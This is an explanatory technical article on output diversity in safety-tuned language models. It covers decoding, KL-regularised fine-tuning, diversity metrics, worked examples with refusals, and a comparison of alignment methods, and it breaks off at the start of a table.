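# Output diversity in safety-tuned language models: deterministic and stochastic policies

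## Policies, sampling and the measurement of diversity

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text (the prompt) and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Repeatedly drawing a piece according to these probabilities and adding it to the text produces a response. Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to many responses, and *output diversity* is how much those responses differ. Output diversity is usually high after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The later training that turns the model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests tends to reduce this diversity.

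Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this loss of diversity in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only on demonstrations, but their summaries varied much less. The tasks were summarisation and instruction following, so the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning also makes refusals more consistent. A consistent model may refuse a request every time, as its developers intended, but it may also answer every time. A model whose response varies will refuse most people and answer a few.

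A *policy* is the probability distribution over responses that a model and its decoding rule produce for a prompt. A deterministic policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, while a stochastic policy samples from several. Responses that are the same in substance form a *mode*. For example, two differently worded refusals that both point to a helpline belong to the same mode, and a flat "no" belongs to another. *Mode coverage* is the number of acceptable modes that keep a usable share of the probability, and *mode collapse* is the loss of acceptable modes during fine-tuning.

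### From token probabilities to text

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the most likely token at each of 100 steps, the response made of those tokens has a probability of only about 0.37, so most of the probability is still on other wordings.

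A decoding rule turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after the software has adjusted them with a *temperature* T by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a model can open its response to a doubtful request with "Sorry", "Sure" or "That", with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum (0.46) gives the second column below.

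| First token | Greedy (T → 0) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Sure | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| That | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled at temperature 0.6 with p = 0.95. At that temperature, the three tokens above have probabilities of roughly 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The first two together exceed 0.95, so "That" is discarded, even though the model originally gave it a probability of 0.1. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. The two studies therefore measured diversity under different decoding rules, so the absolute levels of their scores are not comparable.

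### Two senses of "deterministic"

A policy can give only one response per prompt for two unrelated reasons. Training may have narrowed the distribution until one response has almost all the probability, or the distribution may still be broad but greedy decoding selects only the most probable token at each step.

The model above gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.60. A second model might give "Sorry" 0.98, "Sure" 0.015 and "That" 0.005. Under greedy decoding both models open with "Sorry" on every run, so a tester who runs each prompt once at temperature 0 would conclude that they refuse equally reliably. In a hundred runs at temperature 1, the first model would open with something else about forty times and the second about twice. Only the second model has a narrow trained distribution, and the first is deterministic only while the decoding setting stays greedy.

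Greedy decoding does not reliably find the most probable response. If "Sorry" leads to twenty different refusals with probability 0.03 each, and "Sure" leads to a single compliant answer with probability 0.30, greedy decoding starts with "Sorry" and returns a refusal, although the compliant answer is the most probable single response. As a mode, refusal is still twice as probable as compliance. Claims about what a model is "most likely" to do should therefore specify the unit (token, response or mode). This matters in practice, because O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning had different effects on the diversity of token predictions and on the diversity of generated outputs.

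Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS*, a polemic against deterministic inference, that even runs at temperature 0 sometimes diverge, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can flip a near-tie between two tokens.

### Three ways of fine-tuning, and what safety tuning adds

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each demonstrated token. The training data contains no responses labelled as bad.

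Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People look at two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the model, scores them and shifts probability towards the higher scores in limited steps. To keep the model from drifting into text that merely fools the reward model, developers subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, usually the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

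R(x, y) = reward(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the penalty strength β at 0.05 throughout their main experiments. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For each pair, it calculates how much the log-probability of each response has changed relative to the reference model, and pushes the change for the preferred response above the change for the rejected one. Because only the gap between the two changes matters, training can lower the probability of both responses, provided that the rejected one falls further. The freed probability then goes to responses that nobody compared. Karouzos and colleagues list this effect, known as likelihood displacement, among the proposed mechanisms of diversity loss.

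Safety tuning applies these methods to different data. The demonstrations pair harmful requests with refusals, the comparisons rank a refusal above compliance, and the reward falls when a response contains something dangerous. Developers usually add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too broadly and commit *false refusals*, which are refusals of legitimate questions. The opposite error, answering a request that the model should have refused, is a *false acceptance*. Any training set covers only some kinds of harmful prompt, and prompts from another source or of another type are *out-of-distribution*. In their standard form, none of the three methods rewards a model for keeping several kinds of refusal, except through the tie to the reference model. A model trained on demonstrations that all use the same stock phrase learns to use that phrase.

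### Entropy and the two directions of KL

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the distribution 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 has an entropy of 0.90, and the distribution 0.98 / 0.015 / 0.005 has an entropy of 0.11. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is easier to interpret. It is about 2.5 for the first distribution and 1.1 for the second.

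KL divergence compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between them. The average can run over the trained model's own outputs or over those of the target, and the two choices give different numbers. With π for the trained model and p for the target:

Reverse KL: D(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / p(y)]

Forward KL: D(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / π(y)]

Suppose the target distribution for a harmful request has two good modes, a refusal with an explanation and a refusal that offers a safer alternative. Each has probability 0.495, and a muddled half-answer has the remaining 0.01. One trained model is narrow and puts 0.98 on the explanation and 0.01 on each of the other two responses. Another is broader but less accurate, and puts 0.35 on each good mode and 0.30 on the half-answer.

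For the narrow model, the reverse KL is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.495) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.495) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.01) = 0.67 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.63. The forward KL swaps the two distributions, which gives 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.98) + 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.01) + 0 = −0.34 + 1.93 = 1.59. The broad model's values in the table are calculated the same way.

| Trained model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01) | 0.63 | 1.59 |
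| Broad (0.35 / 0.35 / 0.30) | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Reverse KL strongly favours the narrow model because it penalises the broad model for producing muddled responses, which the target almost never produces. Forward KL strongly favours the broad model because the narrow model hardly ever produces one of the target's modes. If the narrow model assigns a probability of 1.00 to the explanation, its reverse KL rises only to 0.70, while its forward KL becomes infinite.

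People call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering. In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to explain mode collapse in image generators. They argue that standard reward maximisation behaves like reverse KL, so dropping a mode brings no direct gradient penalty, and they build a mode-covering training objective instead. Their experiments are on images, but the inequality behind the argument holds for any distribution.

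Reverse KL is called mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering, but these labels describe what happens when the model cannot match the target exactly, which is usually the case. Both divergences are zero at an exact match, so a model that can match a two-mode target will keep both modes under either. When the match is imperfect, reverse KL favors narrower distributions. The result also depends on the target. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL to the reference model, but the reward shifts the optimum to the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. SFT's cross-entropy loss equals the forward KL from the data plus a constant, so SFT covers whatever modes the demonstrations contain, which may be only one.

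### Scoring a set of responses

Entropy over whole responses treats every rewording as a new outcome, so a model that phrases one idea fifty ways gets a high score. Most studies therefore sample a set of responses, often 16 per prompt, and compute a score from the texts. Such a score might track three properties, which common measures mix together. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) follows a scheme from outside language research and separates them into variety (how many categories are present), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another).

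The simplest count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and *expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD) divides the number of different n-grams in the set by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would give:

EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C))

Here U is the number of distinct n-grams, C the total number and V the vocabulary size, and researchers average the result over n from 1 to 5. The denominator corrects for longer texts containing more distinct n-grams by chance. EAD measures only wording. When Karouzos and colleagues compared an open base model with its reasoning-trained version on story prompts, the reasoning-trained version's stories had more varied wording (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but were more alike in meaning (a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

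That second measure uses Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a network that maps each text to a vector, its *embedding*, with similar meanings close together. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the set, so zero means that all responses have the same embedding. The score depends on which differences the network captures. Friedman and Dieng (2022) also point out in *The Vendi Score* that the average over pairs rises more slowly as the number of modes grows. With two equally common and wholly dissimilar modes, the expected distance between two random draws is 0.50. Four modes give 0.75 and eight give 0.875, so each doubling adds less. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures and found that several outperformed this popular one on variety, balance and disparity, with a graph-based entropy best overall. Their test sets held 10,000 items each, so the ranking may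 not hold for 16 answers to one prompt.

Friedman and Dieng's own measure, the Vendi score, extends the effective number of options to texts that are partly alike. It takes the matrix K of similarities between all n responses, with ones on the diagonal, finds the eigenvalues λ of K/n, and exponentiates their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score of sixteen responses is 1 if they are all identical and 16 if they are wholly dissimilar. If they are split equally among two, four or eight modes, the score is 2, 4 or 8. The user chooses the similarity function, which determines what counts as different. Karouzos and colleagues use SBERT similarities, and they note that agreement between the Vendi score and the SBERT distance is therefore not independent confirmation.

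Natural language inference (NLI) measures diversity by the logical relations between responses. A classifier reads two texts and estimates the probability that one entails or contradicts the other. In the version that Karouzos and colleagues use, the similarity of a pair is the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction, averaged over both orders, and diversity is one minus the mean similarity. Responses that entail each other score near 0, unrelated claims score near 1, and a score above 1 means that contradiction is more probable than entailment on average. The classifiers were trained on single sentences, so researchers have to match or sample sentences from longer responses, and the measure is meaningless for program code. A high score for answers to a moral question may reflect a real range of views or just incoherence, and Karouzos and colleagues could not determine which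 they had found.

For safety, the more serious problem is that these measures give little weight to rare modes. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, observe that the Vendi score's sensitivity to an item is proportional to how common the item is. If 15 of 16 responses to a harmful request are the same refusal and the other is a set of working instructions with zero similarity to it, the average pairwise distance is 0.125 and the Vendi score is 1.26. If all 16 are instead harmless rewordings of a refusal, each with a similarity of 0.8 to every other, the distance is 0.20 and the Vendi score is 2.69. The wholly safe set is more diverse by both measures. A low diversity score therefore does not show that a model refuses reliably, and only a count of the harmful responses can. A high score is not good in itself either. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside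 a measure of quality, since nonsense can also be diverse.

Output length is another confound. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity on instruction following, and suspected that the metrics, designed for short outputs, fail on long ones. The RLHF models also tended to produce longer outputs, and most of the metrics vary with length.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

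All these measures take a set of texts, and what they measure depends on how the set is chosen. For *per-input diversity*, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores. For *across-input diversity*, they pooled the first response to each prompt and scored the 500 responses as a single set.

Diversity per input and diversity across inputs can differ sharply. A model with a deterministic policy might write a carefully fitted refusal for each harmful request and repeat it word for word whenever the request returns. Its outputs then vary considerably across inputs but not at all for a given input. A model with a stochastic policy might draw at random from the same five stock refusals whatever the request, which gives it five modes on each prompt but only five over the whole test set. Resubmitting a request can produce a different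 refusal only from the second model.

In the summarisation experiments, RLHF models were far less diverse than SFT models per input on EAD and SBERT, and slightly less diverse across inputs. The models did not differ meaningfully on NLI in either setting. The small drop across inputs is more surprising, because it means that summaries of unrelated Reddit posts had grown more alike. Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 responses from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The reward model alone does not explain the drop, because these responses were at least as diverse across inputs as those from plain SFT on EAD and SBERT.

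## What KL-regularised training asks of a model: a three-response example

A model can lose diversity in RLHF because the best policy under the penalised reward has little diversity, or because training never reaches that policy. With only three possible responses, the best policy is easy to calculate exactly, which helps distinguish the two causes.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful. The reference model gives a curt refusal (A) with probability 0.50, a refusal with an explanation and an offer of help (B) with probability 0.10, and compliance (C) with probability 0.40. Both refusals earn a reward of 1 and compliance earns 0. Each letter stands for a mode, which includes every wording of that kind of response.

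### Reward without a penalty

The expected reward of a policy is Σ π(y) r(y), an average of the rewards weighted by how often the policy gives each response. An average cannot exceed the largest reward, and a policy that always gives one top-scoring response reaches that limit. Maximising expected reward alone therefore always admits a deterministic optimum, as long as some response attains the highest reward. (A cap on response length guarantees this, because it makes the number of responses finite.)

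If a single response has the highest reward, the only optimal policy is the deterministic one that always gives that response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two familiar reinforcement learning problems, poor exploration and a badly specified reward. Even a trainer who could sample every response, and whose reward captured human preferences perfectly, would end up with a model that gives only the highest-reward response.

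A and B tie in the example, so always giving A, always giving B and any mixture of the two all score 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses this situation for training in which a checker marks each output as correct or incorrect. Every policy that never fails gets the same score, so the objective does not favour a mixture over a single answer. The same holds for safety training that scores only whether a response is harmful.

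Training can still destroy the mixture, even though the objective is indifferent to it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards collapse comes from the expected-return objective itself, and a KL penalty merely opposes it. The example shows one way in which this happens. Represent the policy by three adjustable scores, turn them into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate and rescale to sum to one), and follow the exact gradient of expected reward. Each score then changes at the rate

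π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

A and B both exceed the initial average of 0.60 by the same margin, but A's score rises five times as fast because A is five times as probable. The ratio of A to B grows from 5:1 to about 10.6:1 by the time compliance has fallen to 10%, and to about 33:1 by the time compliance reaches 1%. It keeps growing without limit, but more and more slowly. These numbers are only illustrative, because a real network has billions of shared parameters instead of three separate scores.

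### The optimum with a penalty

Adding the penalty gives the objective

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Both sums run over the policy's own outputs, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), makes it a proper distribution:

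π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and training with a KL penalty amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence between π and π*. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, this equivalence holds only when the objective includes the penalty, which developers leave out of some runs that train models on checkable answers.

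Z cancels when one response is compared with another:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

Only differences in reward matter, and only relative to β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so one cannot tell whether the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used was weak or strong without knowing how widely the rewards were spread.

### The harmful prompt, worked through

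At β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is e² = 7.39 for the two refusals and 1 for compliance. Multiplying these factors by the reference probabilities gives 3.69, 0.74 and 0.40. Dividing each product by their sum, 4.83, gives the second row of the table. The last three rows repeat the calculation with B's reward lowered to 0.9.

| β | Reward of B | A (curt refusal) | B (helpful refusal) | C (compliance) | A:B |
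|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 5:1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.764 | 0.153 | 0.083 | 5:1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.00003 | 5:1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.786 | 0.129 | 0.085 | 6.1:1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.00003 | 13.6:1 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 10⁻²² | 742:1 |

As long as the two refusals, A and B, earn equal rewards, the penalty keeps their ratio the same as in the reference model. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 nearly eliminates compliance, and the freed probability goes to A and B in proportion to what they had, so B becomes more common than in the reference model. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference distribution restricted to refusals (0.833 and 0.167). Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model and proves that, of all the policies that never fail, it is the closest to the reference. In theory, therefore, even an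 arbitrarily small penalty is enough to select one policy from those that reward alone would rank equally.

Two acceptable refusals will rarely get exactly the same score, because most reward models score on a continuous scale. In the standard (Bradley-Terry) form of reward model, a gap of d means that raters prefer the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. At β = 0.02, the optimum turns this slight preference into odds of 742 to 1.

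The formula treats the reward gap between a refusal and compliance the same way as the gap between two refusals. A weak penalty therefore removes harmful probability but also magnifies trivial preferences among safe answers. In the table, a β of about 0.1 acceptably limits both compliance and this magnification, because the first gap is ten times the second. If the reward model gave compliance a score of 0.8, the gaps would be 0.2 and 0.1, and no β would acceptably limit both. At β = 0.1 the model would comply 9% of the time. Lowering β to 0.02 would cut that to about 0.004%, but would also cut the helpful refusal to 0.1%. What any β can achieve is thus limited by how well the reward separates harmful responses from safe ones, relative to the noise among the safe ones.

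### When the target itself has one mode

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base a general diagnosis of mode collapse on this ratio. They conclude that, under common settings, even a policy optimised perfectly with unlimited computing power would have only one mode. They informally define a distribution as multimodal if all high-reward responses have a high probability.

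Small differences in reward are one cause of reduced output diversity. Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. If the KL penalty has weight β = 0.001, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as probable as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of β as commonly used. They tested the prediction on a toy policy over 100 tokens. The trained policy put its probability on the highest-reward token when the penalty was weak, while a strong penalty made it cover the good tokens better, but still imperfectly, and put more probability on bad ones.

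The other cause is the reference model. When two responses earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities in the optimum is the same as in the reference at every β. A correct answer that the reference model rarely gives therefore stays rare relative to the common correct answer, even when the penalty is weak.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, which response is more probable depends on β. In one simulation, a mode with reward 0.75 had a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference, and a mode with reward 1.0 had about −5.95. The two should be equally probable at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy did switch which mode it favoured between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The same happens with the refusals if the small preference is reversed. With a reward of 1 for the helpful refusal and 0.9 for the curt one, they are equally probable at β =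 0.062. At β = 0.02 the helpful refusal is about 30 times as probable as the curt one, so the model is more helpful but again close to deterministic.

This diagnosis is convincing for unequal rewards, but "designed to mode collapse" is an overstatement when rewards are equal. In that case, the optimum preserves the ratio between good responses, and in the example B's share rises from 10% to 17%. Any narrowness among the good responses was already present in the reference model, perhaps because the demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning all used one stock refusal. Whether such a target has one mode is unclear because the definition does not specify how much probability counts as "high". Both refusals appear regularly at a ratio of 5:1, but one of them hardly ever appears at 500:1.

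An experiment in the same paper also shows more collapse than the theory predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a single answer. Most settled on "1", which the original model already favoured. The target would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, something else narrowed these models. The minority of runs that settled on "2" went against the target, which cannot favour the initially less probable answer when rewards are equal.

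### Nonzero and usable probability

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train two models against each other, one to insert errors into mathematical solutions and the other to detect them. They regularise both with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. They argue that collapse cannot occur at the optimum if the reference has full support, meaning that it gives every response a nonzero probability. This claim seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues.

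The premise is reasonable, since a softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The conclusion is also correct if collapse means that a response's probability reaches zero, because the optimum multiplies a positive reference probability by a positive exponential. But the guarantee covers every response at every β, including one whose probability has fallen by a factor of 10⁴³, so it has no practical bearing on mode coverage. In the three-response example, sixteen samples contain at least one helpful refusal 95% of the time when that refusal has probability 0.167. At β = 0.02 with the lower reward, they do so about 2% of the time. If the refusals differ starting with their first token, top-p sampling at 0.95 would then never produce the helpful one, even though its probability is positive.

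An entropy bonus helps only a little at these strengths. In the derivation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a bonus of strength η flattens the reference model's distribution, but the response probabilities still depend exponentially on the reward, now divided by β + η. With β and η both at 0.01, the ratio of curt to helpful refusals is still 332:1.

Full support applies to compliance too, so no positive β makes the probability of a harmful response exactly zero. How often such a response appears over many attempts depends on how large that probability is, as it does for the rare refusal.

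### KL-regularised training as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. At β = 0.5, the prior odds of a curt refusal against compliance are 0.50 to 0.40, or 1.25 to 1. The evidence favours the refusal by a factor of 7.39, so the posterior odds are about 9.2 to 1, which matches their probabilities under π* of 0.764 and 0.083. The two refusals have equal rewards, so the odds between them stay at 5 to 1.

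In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues represent the evidence as a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is acceptable. This requires rewards of zero or less, so 1 is subtracted from each reward in the example, which leaves π* unchanged. A hypothetical judge then approves each response with probability exp(r/β). At β = 0.5, the judge approves every refusal and 13.5% of the compliant answers. Drawing responses from the reference model and keeping only the approved ones gives exactly the distribution 0.764, 0.153 and 0.083. At β = 0.1, the judge approves about one compliant answer in 22,000. If the helpful refusal earns 0.9 and β is 0.02, the judge also rejects all but one in 148 helpful refusals, which is far stricter than a preference of 52.5% to 47.5% could justify.

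Divided by β, the training objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that a response drawn from the reference model is approved. The gap between the bound and the true value is KL(π ‖ π*), and raising the objective narrows it. Statisticians call this variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the nearest distribution in a tractable family.

Korbak and colleagues value this reading mainly because it separates modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing a target distribution, which requires a reward, a reference model and a β. Inference means trying to produce samples from that target, either by fine-tuning or by filtering the reference model's outputs. A model can lack diversity because its developers chose a narrow target, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis of unequal rewards, or because fine-tuning failed to reach a broad one, as seems to have happened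 with the 1s and 2s.

Korbak and colleagues also say that the Bayesian view explains why KL-regularised training preserves the original model's diversity, but this is true only when the evidence is moderate. With a small β, the update gives weak evidence nearly conclusive weight, and the posterior can be as narrow as any deterministic policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same dependence, in which a strong penalty produces a modest update and a weak penalty produces one that treats the observation as absolute truth. Human judgements hardly deserve such weight, since annotators in two RLHF studies that Korbak and colleagues cite agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

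The theory does not specify a value for β. Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on such choices and does not yet explain why, in RLHF experiments, average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Why trained models miss the optimum

The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses and that optimisation reaches convergence. Neither assumption holds for language models. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence. They agree that the ideal optimum preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally correct answers, and attribute the narrowing in ordinary reinforcement learning to the optimisation process.

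The three-response example suggests why stopping early matters. Training starts from the reference model, where the gradient of the KL penalty is zero, so the first updates follow the reward alone and raise the probability of the curt refusal faster than that of the helpful one. Only later does the penalty move the ratio of curt to helpful refusals back towards 5:1, and its effect is weak. Once compliance is gone, the ideal mixture scores 1 − 0.51β and a policy that always gives the curt refusal scores 1 − 0.69β. The difference is 0.018 at β = 0.1 and only 0.00018 at β = 0.001, which is small enough for noise in the reward estimates to hide easily.

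Sampling also adds noise, because training uses only the responses that happen to be drawn. In their path-finding experiments, Nicolicioiu and colleagues used GRPO, which scores responses to the same prompt against one another, in groups of four. In the example, four draws from the reference model contain no helpful refusal 66% of the time. An update from such a group can directly reward the curt refusal but not the helpful one.

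These obstacles do not always keep training from reaching the target. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained a toy policy over 100 actions, half of which were rewarded and lay in two separate regions. After GRPO training, the policy still chose actions from both regions at every positive penalty strength they tried. It was small and flexible enough to represent the target, and training reached it.

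If a network cannot represent the target policy, the best policy it can represent may be far from the target. Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and splits its correct answers exactly as the reference model does. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The first is much closer to the filtered model, but with Dymetman's figures the second scores higher on the training objective when β is below about 0.064, because its extra five points of correctness then outweigh the KL penalty. Similarly, if a safety-tuned model can reduce compliance further only by giving up one of its refusal responses, training with a weak penalty will favour giving it up.

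Weakening the penalty by lowering β brings the optimum for an unrestricted policy with equal rewards closer to the filtered model, with all its diversity, but Dymetman argues that it drives a restricted policy towards a few safe responses. The argument rests on small constructed examples, which do not show how restricted large networks are in this sense.

Even without an explicit penalty, PPO helps keep a model near its reference by limiting the size of each step, and developers can also stop training early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a given KL distance, because they yield more of the measured reward but no more of what the trainer wants. The distance is also a poor guide to which modes survived. In the example, the filtered model is 0.51 from the reference, and the policy that always gives the curt refusal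 is 0.69 from it.

For a more direct check, a developer can use the ratio formula to calculate how common each kind of refusal should be from only the reference probabilities, the rewards and β, then compare the prediction with samples from the trained model. If the two agree, further training won't bring the missing refusals back. To do that, the developer has to change the reward, the reference or β.

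## Six ways of aligning a model, compared on refusals and diversity

A comparison of six alignment methods, published in March 2026, measured both refusals and output diversity. It allows a partial test of whether models must lose variety to become reliable, and whether those with narrower outputs refuse harmful requests more dependably. Both might seem to follow if RLHF generalises better than SFT but produces less varied text.

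### Where the trade-off claim comes from

Kirk and colleagues made the original claim after comparing SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 selection on two tasks. For summarisation, they trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing models trained on AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The test prompts came from AlpacaEval, which pools prompts from several public collections, and Sequential Instructions, where each prompt has several steps that build on one another. GPT-4 compared every output with a reference answer.

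RLHF beat SFT on all of these test sets, but that alone doesn't show better generalisation, because a model that is better everywhere will also be better on unfamiliar prompts. The *generalisation gap*, the score on familiar prompts minus the score on unfamiliar ones, was about the same for both methods on summarisation and on AlpacaEval. RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions. The RLHF model's win rate against SFT also rose by about 3.5 points between the familiar prompts and AlpacaEval. Kirk and colleagues call the results mixed once they control for performance on familiar prompts.

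The loss of diversity, by contrast, appeared only in the summaries. It recurred in OPT, another family of open models from Meta, at all five sizes tested. In the largest (6.7 billion parameters), SBERT diversity per input was 0.06 after RLHF and 0.45 after SFT. The best evidence for generalisation and the best evidence for lost diversity therefore come from different models and tasks.

A later theoretical result also leaves open whether RLHF generalises better than SFT. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. They prove that the generalisation error of the policy that performs best on the training data has a bound proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. Bounds of this kind normally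 concern new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and this one covers only RLHF.

### Best-of-16, KTO and ORPO

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to harmful requests in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a paper from the student workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL. They started with LLaMA-7B, the 2023 model that Kirk and colleagues had used, and an SFT version of it trained on AlpacaFarm demonstrations. From the SFT model they built five alternatives, one with PPO, one with DPO and three with the methods described below.

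Best-of-16 leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged, so it can only choose among responses that the SFT model writes. If that model refuses a request 1% of the time, 16 samples include at least one refusal about 15% of the time, so even a perfect reward model could not raise the refusal rate above about 15%.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs of responses, only a label on each response as desirable or undesirable. For a response y, training computes

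u = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and compares u with a baseline z, an estimate of the model's overall KL divergence from the reference. It then raises σ(β(u − z)) for desirable responses and σ(β(z − u)) for undesirable ones, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The curve flattens at both ends, so a response that is already far from the baseline has little further effect. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

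ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) has no reference model. Its loss adds two terms:

loss = cross-entropy on the preferred response − λ log σ(log [odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)])

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the model's average probability per token for that response, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The cross-entropy term is ordinary SFT on the preferred responses. It replaces the KL penalty by keeping the model close to those responses.

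### Training data, test prompts and judge

PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO used the same training mixture of 9,686 examples from AlpacaFarm and 10,796 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Janiak and colleagues selected PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that had one safe and one unsafe response. The reward model for PPO and best-of-16 was also trained on this mixture, while the SFT model was trained only on AlpacaFarm.

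| Test set | Prompts | Kind | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
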